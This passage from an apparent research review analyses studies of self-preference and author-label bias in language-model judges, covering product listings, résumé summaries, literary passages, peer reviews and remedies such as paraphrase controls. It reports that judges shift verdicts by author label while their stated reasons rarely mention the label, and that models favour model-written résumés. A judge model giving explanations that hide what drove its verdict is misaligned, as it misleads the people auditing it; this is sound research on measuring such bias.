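Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ measures how attractive writer i's text is to all deciders, and bⱼ measures how strongly decider j favors model-written text in general. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium, the additional preference a model has for its own text. Because each model appears once as its own judge, the general effects cancel, and the estimate of γ is the average share for a model's own text minus the average share for other models' text.

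Żatuchin then used a permutation test to check whether chance could produce the estimated premium. If models don't favor their own text, it should not matter which decider counts as "self" for each writer. Żatuchin therefore calculated the premium for each of the 120 ways to pair the five writers with the five deciders. The p-value is the proportion of these pairings with a premium at least as large as the real one.

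| Items | Own text | Other models' text | Premium | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | 0.14 |

The pooled premium is about 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6 points. Seventeen of the 120 pairings gave a premium at least that large. The writer was the decider that chose its own descriptions most often in only four of the 15 sets (five writers for each of three kinds of item).

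The film result comes closest to showing self-preference, but the film data are also the noisiest. For example, when GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, three runs with the same prompts gave shares of 54%, 66% and 70%. Unclear answers rose from 22 to 142 out of 500 over those runs.

A regression on the individual choices would have suggested a clear effect, with a pooled estimate almost four standard errors above zero. This would have been misleading because the regression treats thousands of choices as separate evidence about self-preference. The variance in shares across combinations of writer and decider was about four times what random variation in individual choices would produce, so something about particular combinations was affecting whole groups of choices at once. With five models, only five combinations had the same model as writer and decider. The permutation test allows for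 this because it moves whole columns of results together.

Żatuchin estimated by simulation that the pooled test would have detected an own-model premium of 5 points 97% of the time and one of 3.4 points 80% of the time. The non-significant result is therefore strong evidence against a premium of 5 points or more in these experiments, but the test could easily have missed a premium of 2 or 3 points. Repeating the same experiment more times would not help much, and adding models would help more. Five models with 3,000 choices for each combination would give an 85% chance of detecting a 5-point premium, while eight models would give about the same chance with only 200 choices for each.

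Position bias might have hidden a larger premium. In the 27 runs for which the public files record position, Żatuchin identified the items where a decider chose the same position in both orders. These made up between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Removing them changed the share for a single combination of writer and decider by 0.145 on average and by as much as 0.42.

When Llama judged product descriptions, position decided 72% of items with its own text and 26% of items with other models' text. Across all items, Llama chose its own text at a rate almost 20 points lower than other models' text, which looks like dislike of its own writing. On the items that position did not decide, the difference was only 2 points, in favor of its own text. Mixtral's apparent preference for its own product descriptions also shrank, from 12 points to almost nothing, when the items decided by position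 were excluded. Averaged over the four sets of results that allow this comparison, position decided 42% of cases with a model's own text and 41% with other models' text. This suggests that position did not hide a general preference among models for their own text, although four sets are not many.

Żatuchin also applied the test to a four-model experiment from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan and colleagues, 2024), in which each model answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a document collection and one written by a model. The premium was much larger, at +0.148, with p = 0.042, the lowest value possible with only 24 pairings. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question also contains the answer the model would already give, so the model may favor the passage because of that answer. The two Llama models also favored each other's passages almost as strongly as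 their own. In Laurito and colleagues' product experiment, both descriptions come from the same facts, so agreement with what a model would already say is a less likely explanation.

Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. Whether models share a preference matters to such a business, because if they do, a company can write one text for all of them. But the re-analysis matches all 75 published shares and uses public counts, so other researchers can check the calculations.

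On this evidence, all five models prefer model-written text, with no detectable preference for a model's own text. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models might behave differently.

### Résumé summaries by people and by models

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used a similar design for job applications and described the result as self-preference. They started with 2,245 résumés that users of LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, had written before language models were in common use. The résumés covered 24 occupations, from teaching to engineering, and each included a short "executive summary" of the applicant's experience and aims.

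The researchers removed this summary and gave the rest of the résumé to nine language models, each of which wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then saw only its own summary and the applicant's, in random order, and answered which candidate's résumé was stronger.

Self-preference was measured as the probability that the model selects its own summary minus the probability that it selects the applicant's. Since the model has to select one, a gap of 80 points means it selects its own summary 90% of the time. Eight of the nine models had gaps between 26 and 98 points. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model.

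Such a gap might only mean that the models write better summaries. Xu and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. The first was a regression of the kind that leaderboards use, with a long list of measured features as controls:

- length and the use of long words
- tone, including how analytical, confident and positive the text sounds
- grammar, such as pronouns, prepositions and the balance of verbs and adjectives
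- two automatic measures of how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé.

The coefficient β on authorship gives the log-odds that a model selects its own summary when all these features are equal, and the researchers convert it into a gap:

gap = e^β/(1 + e^β) − 1/(1 + e^β)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305. This gives probabilities of 91% and 9%, and so a gap of 82 points. The larger models' gaps ranged from 67 to 82 points. These are the figures that the paper reports as a self-preference of 67% to 82%, and they are easy to misread as selection rates. The corresponding selection rates are about 83% to 91%. (A two-page version that Xu and colleagues published in October 2025 gave a range of 68% to 92%.)

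"Controlling for quality" overstates what this regression does. It adjusts for length and tone, which are features of presentation, so it removes part of the presentation effect that the experiment created. The controls also do not directly record whether a summary mentions a degree, a language or an award.

The second check used 18 paid annotators, three for each of six types of comparison, and each annotator judged 30 pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still tended to select their own summaries when the annotators preferred the applicant's.

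But the annotators and the models had different tasks. The annotators had a link to the full résumé and were asked which summary represented it more effectively. The models were asked which candidate was stronger, without seeing the résumé. Someone can reasonably find one summary clearer but the other candidate stronger. The sample was also small. When Llama compared its own summaries with GPT-4o's, the annotator-based estimate of its bias was 13 points, with a 95% interval from −22 to 47.

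### Did the new summaries add evidence?

The largest problem is that the new summaries could contain different facts. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant's summary says they want a customer service job, have a friendly attitude and can solve complex network issues. GPT-4o's version leaves out the network issues and mentions fluency in English and Twi, a degree from Ohio State University, proficiency in Microsoft Office and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook.

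GPT-4o could have taken all of these additions from elsewhere in the résumé rather than inventing them. But the deciding model was not given the rest of the résumé. In the text it received, one candidate had a degree and two languages, and the other mentioned neither. Choosing the first is at least partly a response to evidence. Xu and colleagues left out the rest of the résumé because it was the same for both versions, but including it would have made the comparison fairer, because the degree would then have appeared on both sides.

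They also ran a version that comes closer to a pure presentation effect. Here the models revised the applicant's own summary. The prompt told them to keep every claim, add no skills or achievements, and avoid exaggerating. The following gaps, in percentage points, come from applying the formula to the paper's coefficients:

| Model | New summary from the rest of the résumé | Revision of the applicant's summary |
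|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |

The preference persists when the models work from the same claims. GPT-4 Turbo's gap hardly changes, while GPT-4o's and Qwen's fall by about 30 points. Extra facts may explain those drops, but so may style, because a revision stays closer to the original's style. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

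Even the revisions did not always preserve the strength of the evidence. One applicant claimed a "proven ability to establish rapport with clients". DeepSeek's revision changed this to a proven track record of building strong client relationships, which suggests past results as well as ability. Llama 3.2 1B's revision for the same applicant added experience in driving business growth. A recruiter who took the words literally would have some reason to favor the revised versions. The gaps in the right-hand column therefore estimate a presentation effect better than those on the left, but may still be somewhat too high.

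### Whose style do the models prefer?

A model's preference for its own summaries over people's doesn't establish self-preference. The invented table above had the same pattern, with both models choosing GPT-4's text 90% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' comparisons with human text, each model judged only its own writing. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed other models to judge the same pairs, for example DeepSeek choosing between GPT-4o's summary and the applicant's.

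Their comparisons between models are more informative. Before any controls, DeepSeek selected its own new summaries over GPT-4o's by 28 points, and GPT-4o also selected DeepSeek's over its own, by 39 points. DeepSeek preferred its own summaries to Llama's by 69 points, and Llama slightly preferred DeepSeek's too. GPT-4o preferred its own to Llama's by 45 points, while Llama showed almost no preference between the two. These results mostly fit a common ranking, with DeepSeek first, GPT-4o second and Llama third, although Llama's choices responded only weakly to the differences. There may also be some self-preference, since DeepSeek favored its own summaries much more strongly than Llama favored them.

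The revisions lead to a similar conclusion. After the controls, GPT-4o preferred both DeepSeek's and Llama's revisions to its own, and DeepSeek and Llama preferred their own to GPT-4o's. DeepSeek and Llama were the only pair in which each model favored itself over the other, by 9 and 6 points. The large gaps between models and people are therefore better described as a preference for model-written text. Particular models might have a smaller self-preference, but the comparisons with human summaries cannot show it.

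### Shortlists and remedies

Xu and colleagues also simulated how the preference might affect hiring. In each run, they entered five candidates twice, once with the original summary and once with a summary written by the model making the selection. The model selected four of the ten entries for interview. With no preference, an average of two of the four would have the model's summary. Averaged over GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B, entries with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in those such as agriculture and automobiles.

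The simulation used the new summaries, so it shares the problem of added facts. It also assumes that exactly half of the entries use the deciding model. If nearly everyone in a real pool used a similar model, few applicants would gain from the advantage because most would have it, while those who wrote their own summaries could do even worse.

One of the two remedies Xu and colleagues tried was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a résumé and to focus on the quality of its content. This reduced the gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek. They interpret this as weakening the model's recognition of its own text. But the instruction could also reduce the influence of style in a model that doesn't recognize its own text, so the result doesn't show which mechanism is responsible.

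The other remedy was a majority vote between the large model and two small Llama models with little or no self-preference. The gaps fell further than with the first remedy, to between 23 and 30 points, but adding two judges that vote at random would also have reduced them. If the large model selects its own summary with probability p, and the two others vote at random, the majority selects it with probability p/2 + 1/4. GPT-4o's 91% would become about 70%, cutting the gap from 82 points to 41 without improving any model's judgment. Random votes would also weaken good decisions. If the large model picked the better of two candidates 80% of the time, the majority would do so only 65% of the time. Before adopting this remedy, an employer would need to know how well the panel chooses between candidates who really differ.

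### A bundle of changes

When a model rewrites a listing, it may change the vocabulary, the order of the facts, the grammar, the tone and the length. An experiment that compares the result with the original measures the combined effect of these changes. That may be enough for a seller deciding whether to have a model rewrite a listing, but someone trying to correct the decider would need to know which changes caused the preference.

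Sales language is one possible explanation for the models' apparent preference for AI text, at least for products. In an exploratory study, Wang found that all five models tested favored sales copy over a neutral description of a tool. Laurito and colleagues' prompt asked for attractive advertisements, so the models choosing between the texts may have responded partly to stronger selling. Laurito and colleagues also suggest that people's prose contains signs of class, nationality or other social identities that model-written prose lacks. The preference could then be partly a prejudice against certain social groups. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

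The design also measures the bundle's effect only when the items are equal. If the effects of description and quality added on the log-odds scale, the 89% for GPT-4's product descriptions would outweigh a large difference in quality. But no pair in the experiment offered the deciders a better product with a worse description.

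## One text under different author labels

Laurito and colleagues changed the prose and left its author unnamed. The opposite experiment keeps the text identical and changes only its stated source, such as a filename or a line that attributes the text to an AI. A systematic change in the judge's scores must then come from the label. This avoids the main difficulty with rewritten listings and résumés, which is that rewriting can change the facts.

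The author label can still provide information that the text does not. For example, someone who cannot check a medical answer has some reason to care whether a doctor wrote it. The case for ignoring the label is strongest when the judge has the whole text and only has to grade how well it is written.

### Six filenames

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026), an economist at Cardiff University, asked three current models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) to score the writing quality of four texts from 0 to 10. The texts were Popov's own unpublished work: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, part of a popular book, and a short exam answer on Cournot's model of competition between firms. The filename was either "Document" alone or "Document" plus "from" and a name (Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). Each model scored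 every combination of text and filename 152 times, each time in a new conversation, which gave 10,944 scores in total.

Compared with the neutral filename and "Sergey", the AI names lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT and 0.20 for Gemini, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude. These effects are small on a ten-point scale, although all the scores lay between 2.5 and 6.8. Three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76% of Claude's answers, so a label mostly changes how often Claude gives each value, rather than shifting every score by the same amount. For example, if one run in ten moves from 3.5 to 4.5, the average rises by 0.1.

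The effects on single documents were often much larger, and some had opposite signs:

| Comparison | Assignment | Book | Chess | Cournot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: its own name against rival AI names | −0.09 | −0.56 | −0.49 | +0.75 | −0.10 |
| Gemini: "Chen" against "Sergey" | −0.11 | −0.35 | +0.01 | +0.24 | −0.05 |
| GPT: "Chen" against "Sergey" | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

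### What a small average can hide

With Gemini as the judge, changing the author's name from "Sergey" to "Chen" lowers the book chapter's score by 0.35 points and raises the Cournot exam answer's score by 0.24. If the two texts had equal scores under "Sergey" and were competing for one prize, the exam answer would lead by 0.59 points with "Chen" on both. The average effect on the two texts is only about −0.06, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that the name hardly matters.

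More repetitions would not help, because the two effects are already far larger than their standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04. The average is still the right figure for judging whether authors called Chen are disadvantaged as a group, at least on documents like these, but it does not reliably predict how the name affects any one author's text.

Popov separates the two kinds of bias by treating the effect of label ℓ on document k as a sum:

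effect(ℓ, k) = b(ℓ) + c(ℓ, k)

Here b is the persistent part, which is the same for every document, and c is the part specific to one document. The persistent share is the variance of b divided by the combined variance of b and c. For Claude, the standard deviations of b and c were 0.11 and 0.22, so the persistent share was 0.0121/(0.0121 + 0.0484), or about 20%. This estimate was very uncertain because there were only four documents, and the 95% interval ran from about 10% to 88%.

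The second study therefore used 90 texts, which three models wrote from 30 briefs. Popov added two more filenames, "v2" and "Catherine", and collected 25,920 scores from the same judges. The persistent share was 64% for GPT, 63% for Gemini and 18% for Claude. These estimates are close to the first study's and have much narrower intervals. The document-specific part was only a little over a third of the variance for GPT and Gemini, so Popov's conclusion that this part is frequently the stronger fits only Claude.

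Hiding the author's name removes the whole bias, whereas adding a tenth of a point to every text with an AI's name on it would correct only the persistent part.

### Human and AI labels on the same passages

Haverals and Martin (2026) measured much larger shifts in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, the full account of the Princeton study mentioned earlier. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote versions of 30 of these exercises. Then 556 people and 13 models chose whether Queneau's passage, in English translation, or GPT-4's better fitted the style. Some comparisons had no author labels, some had correct labels, and some had swapped labels. In a second study, 14 models judged passages that the same 14 models had written. The table shows how often evaluators chose the AI-written passage.

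| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Shift from correct to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | +13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | +34.3 points |
| 14 models (second study) | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | +25.8 points |

Without labels, the choices were close to even. With labels, both people and models shifted toward whichever passage was labelled human, and the models shifted more. The last column gives the difference between two opposite labellings, so its figures are larger than the effect of adding labels to an unlabelled pair. Compared with no labels, the 13 models chose the AI passage about 20 points less often when the labels were correct and about 15 points more often when they were swapped.

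The original labels named Queneau, so the models might have been deferring to a famous writer. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". The shifts were of similar size both times, so fame probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

In the second study, the decision changed in 32.5% of 5,846 pairs when only the labels changed (the flip rate). Combined with the net shift of 25.8 points, this implies that roughly 29% of choices moved toward the human-labeled passage and 3% moved away from it. Some models would have changed their answer on a rerun, but random changes would not favor one direction so heavily.

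One exercise was a lipogram, a text that must avoid a given letter, here e, so anyone can check whether it follows the rule. GPT-4's version contained nine e's. The models still chose it in 23 of 36 runs when it was falsely labeled as human, compared with 11 of 38 when it was labeled correctly. People chose it less often under the false label (6 of 33) than under the correct one (12 of 31). The numbers are small, and the models may not have noticed the violations, since language models are known to be bad at counting letters.

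The models' stated reasons changed along with their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science fiction vocabulary under the correct label and dismissed the same words as excessive under the AI label. An auditor who read only the second explanation would see what looked like an ordinary literary opinion. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) swapped labels between fixed pairs of answers for six older judges. The judges tended to favor text labelled as human over text labelled as a language model's, but their explanations usually mentioned the source in no more than 2% of cases. Asking a judge for its reasons is therefore a weak check on label effects.

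### "Your own" and "another language model"

A model's name also carries a reputation, so a judge that favors text labelled with its own name may be responding to that reputation rather than favoring itself. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 blog posts that the three models had written. Claude picked its own posts as best 60% of the time under correct labels, but only 18% when they had Gemini's name on them. Gemini picked its own correctly labelled posts 11% of the time, and picked ChatGPT's posts 61% of the time when they had Claude's name. The study covered only ten titles, but it suggests that a name's reputation can affect a judge's choice more than whether the name is its own.

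Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed both the authors' names and their prose style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a shared pool of 200 sentences, such as a description of a character or an event. The sentences were ready-made, so none of the selections contained prose by the model that made it. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7.

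Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also scored its selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a regression similar to Żatuchin's that accounted for strict judges, models that generally choose well, and repeated scores of the same selection.

Across all ten judges, a model's own selections scored 0.18 points higher. The difference fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out two judges that put at least 81% of their scores on two adjacent values. A judge that scores everything alike will also give its own weak selections high marks, which can look like self-preference.

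Chae and colleagues conclude that self-preference disappears under these controls, which is a bit too strong. They also ran a version of the analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. Its estimate was again 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.44, and the effect varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41. So there was no reliable average self-preference, but some judges may well favor their own selections while others mark them down. The average can hide such differences between judges, as it can between Popov's documents.

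The labels had a much clearer effect. The researchers matched each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally. They then showed the judge each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Selections scored 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the other, regardless of who had made them, and the difference went in the same direction for all ten judges. Compared with the scores they gave without labels, six judges scored selections higher when labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "another language model" label, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores under the "own" label.

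A replication with research proposals gave a more mixed result. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Neither label refers to a human author, so these experiments do not measure the penalty for AI authorship that Haverals and Martin found.

### Labels and wording as separate treatments

A model can prefer product descriptions written by models and still mark down text labeled as AI-written. The first finding comes from an experiment that compared different texts without author labels, and the second from one that changed only the label on the same text.

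Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both at once in *Label Effects*. They took 150 health questions, each with an answer by a human professional and one by GPT-4o, and showed every answer under both a human and an AI label. All eight judge models gave higher trust ratings to GPT-4o's answers than to the professionals', averaged over the labels. All eight also rated the same answers lower under the AI label, though not every one of these differences was significant. Forty people showed the same pattern on a five-point scale:

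| Actual writer | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Comparing scores across a row shows the effect of the label, and comparing them down a column shows the effect of the text. Only the label effect is purely presentational, because the two answers to a question may differ in content as well as style. When both were correctly labeled, GPT-4o's answers still scored higher, 3.78 to 3.67. In the Queneau experiment, correctly labeled AI passages did much worse, because the models had no overall preference for them to begin with.

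Popov's second study shows the same separation in newer judges. GPT and Gemini favored their own writing but marked down texts labeled as an AI's. Under the neutral filename, GPT scored its own texts 0.34 points higher than its general severity and the texts' general quality would predict, and Gemini scored its own 0.55 higher. Claude scored its own 0.28 lower. All three scored the same texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under an AI's name than under a person's.

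An online seller who has a model write a listing normally doesn't label it as AI-written, so only the wording effect applies. If a marketplace required disclosure, the label might cancel some of the wording advantage, but subtracting the label effect measured on literary exercises from the wording effect measured on product listings wouldn't show how much.

### Labels in tests and in use

Experiments usually put the label right beside the text, where it is hard to miss, and a judge might reasonably assume that the user wants it considered. The label might also reveal that the exercise tests for bias, which could lead a model to suppress an effect it would show in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues found that open-weight models gave the label more attention per token than the answer, and that a meaningless "[TAG]" often drew the most. Attention weights do not establish what caused a score, but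 this finding suggests that a label is prominent simply because it is there.

A label's effect can also depend on how the label reaches the judge. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt because the service that connected to the models removed the names of uploaded files. In that setup, Claude's name raised the score Claude gave the Cournot answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When Popov ran Claude through a different setup, with the text still in the prompt, the scores were almost identical, at 5.57 and 5.58. With an uploaded file, the label lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. This was an exploratory check on one document and one model, but it gives little reason to expect a label effect in one application to appear in another.

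The effect of a label also depends on the task. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained fallacies. People rated the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 under a human label and 2.53 under an AI label, while the models' ratings hardly changed. Labels may sway models less when there is an argument to check, or ratings may move less than forced choices between similar texts. In Saraf and colleagues' experiment, false labels shifted choices by up to 50 percentage points but ratings by at most 12% of the scale.

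Chae and colleagues acknowledge that in real use a judge often has no explicit information about authorship. Scientific peer review is becoming an exception, as the machine learning conference ICLR now requires every submission to include a statement on the use of AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) varied only this statement in 150 real submissions and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. Stating that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments significantly lowered the ratings given by three reviewers, and stating that AI had done everything lowered the ratings given by all six.

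A reviewer may have some reason to doubt experiments that an AI ran. Leysen and colleagues reply that a reviewer with such doubts should examine the evidence more closely, and that these reviewers lowered the rating without checking any code or data. The reply is persuasive for flaws that a reviewer could find in the paper, but less so for flaws that only whoever ran the experiments could have caught.

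They also simulated a venue that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, and added a disclosure of agent use to one otherwise accepted paper at a time. For Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible rating, the disclosure lowered the most likely rating by only 0.11 points on a ten-point scale. Even so, it raised the rejection rate for these papers by 13 percentage points compared with a second review without the disclosure. When the venue instead ranked papers by Jev's probability-weighted average rating, which separates them much more finely, the disclosure lowered the rating by 0.44 points on average and raised the rejection rate by 77 percentage points.

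## Paraphrase and style transfer as controls

A *paraphrase control* tests the effect of wording by rewording an option while keeping its meaning and checking whether the model's choice changes. Style transfer does the same but rewrites the option in a chosen style, such as plain or humorous prose.

### Three procedures

All three procedures need a baseline, in which the decider chooses between the original texts several times in both orders. The simplest next step is to reword one option:

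1. A model that is not the decider and wrote neither text rewords one of them, keeping every claim at its original strength.
2. The researcher compares the facts in the two versions and discards rewordings that changed any.
3. The decider chooses again, with the same prompt and the same orders.
4. The researcher compares the flip rate with the rate at which choices change when the decider simply sees the original texts again.

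Extra flips mean that the wording of that option affected the choice. If there are none, other rewordings could still affect it, because this one may have kept the length, tone and order of the points. The wording may also have weakened a preference without reversing it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested models that return a probability for each option by making changes that should not matter, such as swapping two answers or padding one. In most of these tests, 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. A researcher who tests only pairs with an obvious winner can therefore miss an effect that would decide close calls.

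Results from this procedure vary. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that small changes in wording made leading reward models reverse their preferences, and that some became less accurate than guessing. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges had to find the step at which a recorded attempt at a task went wrong. Rewording the reasoning at that step moved GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 61.1% to 62.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts flip in both directions, so counting the flips is also useful.

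Another approach is to rewrite both options into a common style:

1. One outside model rewrites both texts with the same instruction, for example "plain prose, about 100 words".
2. The researcher checks each rewrite against its own original.
3. The decider chooses between the two rewrites.

If a model makes the same choice after the options are rewritten, the choice did not depend on the differences in style that the rewriting removed. If the choice changes, those differences probably contributed, unless the rewriter damaged one text more than the other. For example, a strict word limit removes more information from a detailed listing than from a sparse one.

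The most drastic procedure removes the prose altogether:

1. A model extracts the claims in each text as short, standalone sentences, including any qualifications.
2. The researcher gives matching claims the same wording and puts both lists in the same order.
3. The decider chooses between the lists.

Two listings for the same kettle should reduce to the same list of facts. If they don't, the listings gave different facts, and the researcher knows this before asking the model to choose. When the options are different items and the model chooses the same one from the lists as from the original descriptions, the listed facts are enough to produce that choice. A changed choice is harder to interpret, because reducing a description to a list also removes explanation and clarity, which a judge of helpfulness should reward.

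The usefulness of these controls depends heavily on how the facts are extracted. The prompt in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) limits the output to 20 neutral sentences with one fact each, so a very detailed answer would lose some of its facts. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), the judge breaks an answer into claims before giving a verdict. That may focus it on the facts, but it still receives the original prose, so the style can influence it.

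### Disguising the judge's own answer

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used rewording to test whether judges favor their own answers because they recognize them. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 4,200 words and four possible answers to each question. Each model chose an answer and gave a short reason. A judge then saw the passage, its own answer and reason, and another model's answer and reason, and had to say which answer was correct.

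The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer and dropped verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. They were most interested in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, and they call picking it anyway "harmful self-preference".

Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five main judges became less likely to pick their own wrong answers. The table gives the figures for four other judges. Recognition is the share of all cases in which the judge correctly said which answer was its own.

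| Judge | Picked its own wrong answer | After two synonyms | Recognition | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Swapping in two synonyms reduced harmful self-preference by 3 to 7 points. Some of the remaining 60% or 70% comes from repeated mistakes rather than favoritism. A model that misread the passage when answering will often misread it again when judging, and would then pick the same wrong answer whoever had written it. The drop after the edit is therefore better evidence of a wording effect than the level before the edit. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-tests the result by swapping the judges.

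The synonyms might also have made the answer slightly worse. To check, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer, and those judges' preferences moved much less. This suggests that the edit mattered mainly because the answer was the judge's own. Recognition is less convincing as an explanation for all the models, because Mistral hardly ever identified its own answer even before the edit, yet its preference for that answer fell the most.

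An edit that reduces a judge's preference for its own answers also makes some of its correct verdicts wrong. Overall accuracy, which includes cases where the judge's own answer was right, rose by up to 5.4 points for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

The researchers then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both were in the judge's own words. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. They think that once the styles match, the judge prefers the answer it agrees with. The judge may also have paraphrased badly when it thought the rival's answer was wrong, and the human quality check they report covered the synonym edits, not the paraphrases.

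To put style and belief in conflict, one experiment paired the judge's explanation with the rival's answer, and the rival's explanation with the judge's answer. The three stronger judges became more willing to accept the rival's correct answer when the explanation was their own, while the two weaker judges became less willing. So wording and agreement with the judge's own answer both seem to matter, at least for the stronger judges.

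### Putting both answers into one style

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, allowed for differences in quality by comparing each judge with outside "gold" judges. They call their measure the DBG score:

DBG score = share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the outside judges pick that answer

For example, Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while the outside judges picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's self-preference score is −2.2 points. Llama picked Qwen's answers 50% of the time, so comparing only the two models' choices would suggest that Qwen slightly prefers its own answers.

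As with other effects measured in percentage points, the same bias gives a smaller score when the answers are unevenly matched.

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous. In a comparison between two versions of Llama 3.1, the attractive style reduced the smaller model's score from 18.7 to 7.2 points and the larger model's from 3.3 to 1.4. With the humorous style, the scores for two Qwen2.5 models fell from 8.4 to 5.9 and from 2.0 to 1.2.

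These scores depend on the quality of the outside judges, which were language models that agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. Adding the two models' scores removes this dependence. Suppose the small model picks its own answers in a share *a* of cases, the large model picks the small one's in a share *b*, and the outside judges pick the small one's in a share *g*. The scores are then *a* − *g* and *g* − *b*, which add up to *a* − *b*. For the Llama pair, this sum fell from 22.0 to 8.6 points, so the two models disagreed much less about whose answers were better.

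This is consistent with style causing much of the disagreement. The same result would also appear if rewriting blurred real differences between the answers, because two judges that are both guessing would both arrive at a 50% share. To check that rewriting preserved meaning, Chen and colleagues only plotted numerical representations of the texts before and after, and these overlapped. That check could miss a lost example or a changed number.

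### Perplexity

One proposed explanation for these preferences is that judges like text they find predictable. A language model reads a text token by token and gives each token a probability based on what came before. *Perplexity* measures how surprising the whole text is to that model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p over the tokens)

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity would be 4, the same as for an even choice among four tokens at each step. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, since it tends to generate tokens to which it gives high probability.

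Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on Chatbot Arena conversations with human votes. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and found that most of the judges favored the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For four of the six judges in the main analysis, it made little difference whether one of the answers was their own. They concluded that self-preference is really a preference for familiar text.

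Of the judges Wataoka and colleagues tested, GPT-4 had by far the strongest self-preference. It picked its own answer in 94.5% of cases where people preferred it, but picked the rival's answer in only 42.5% of cases where people preferred that one. The researchers could not get perplexities for GPT-4, so they could not test the explanation on it.

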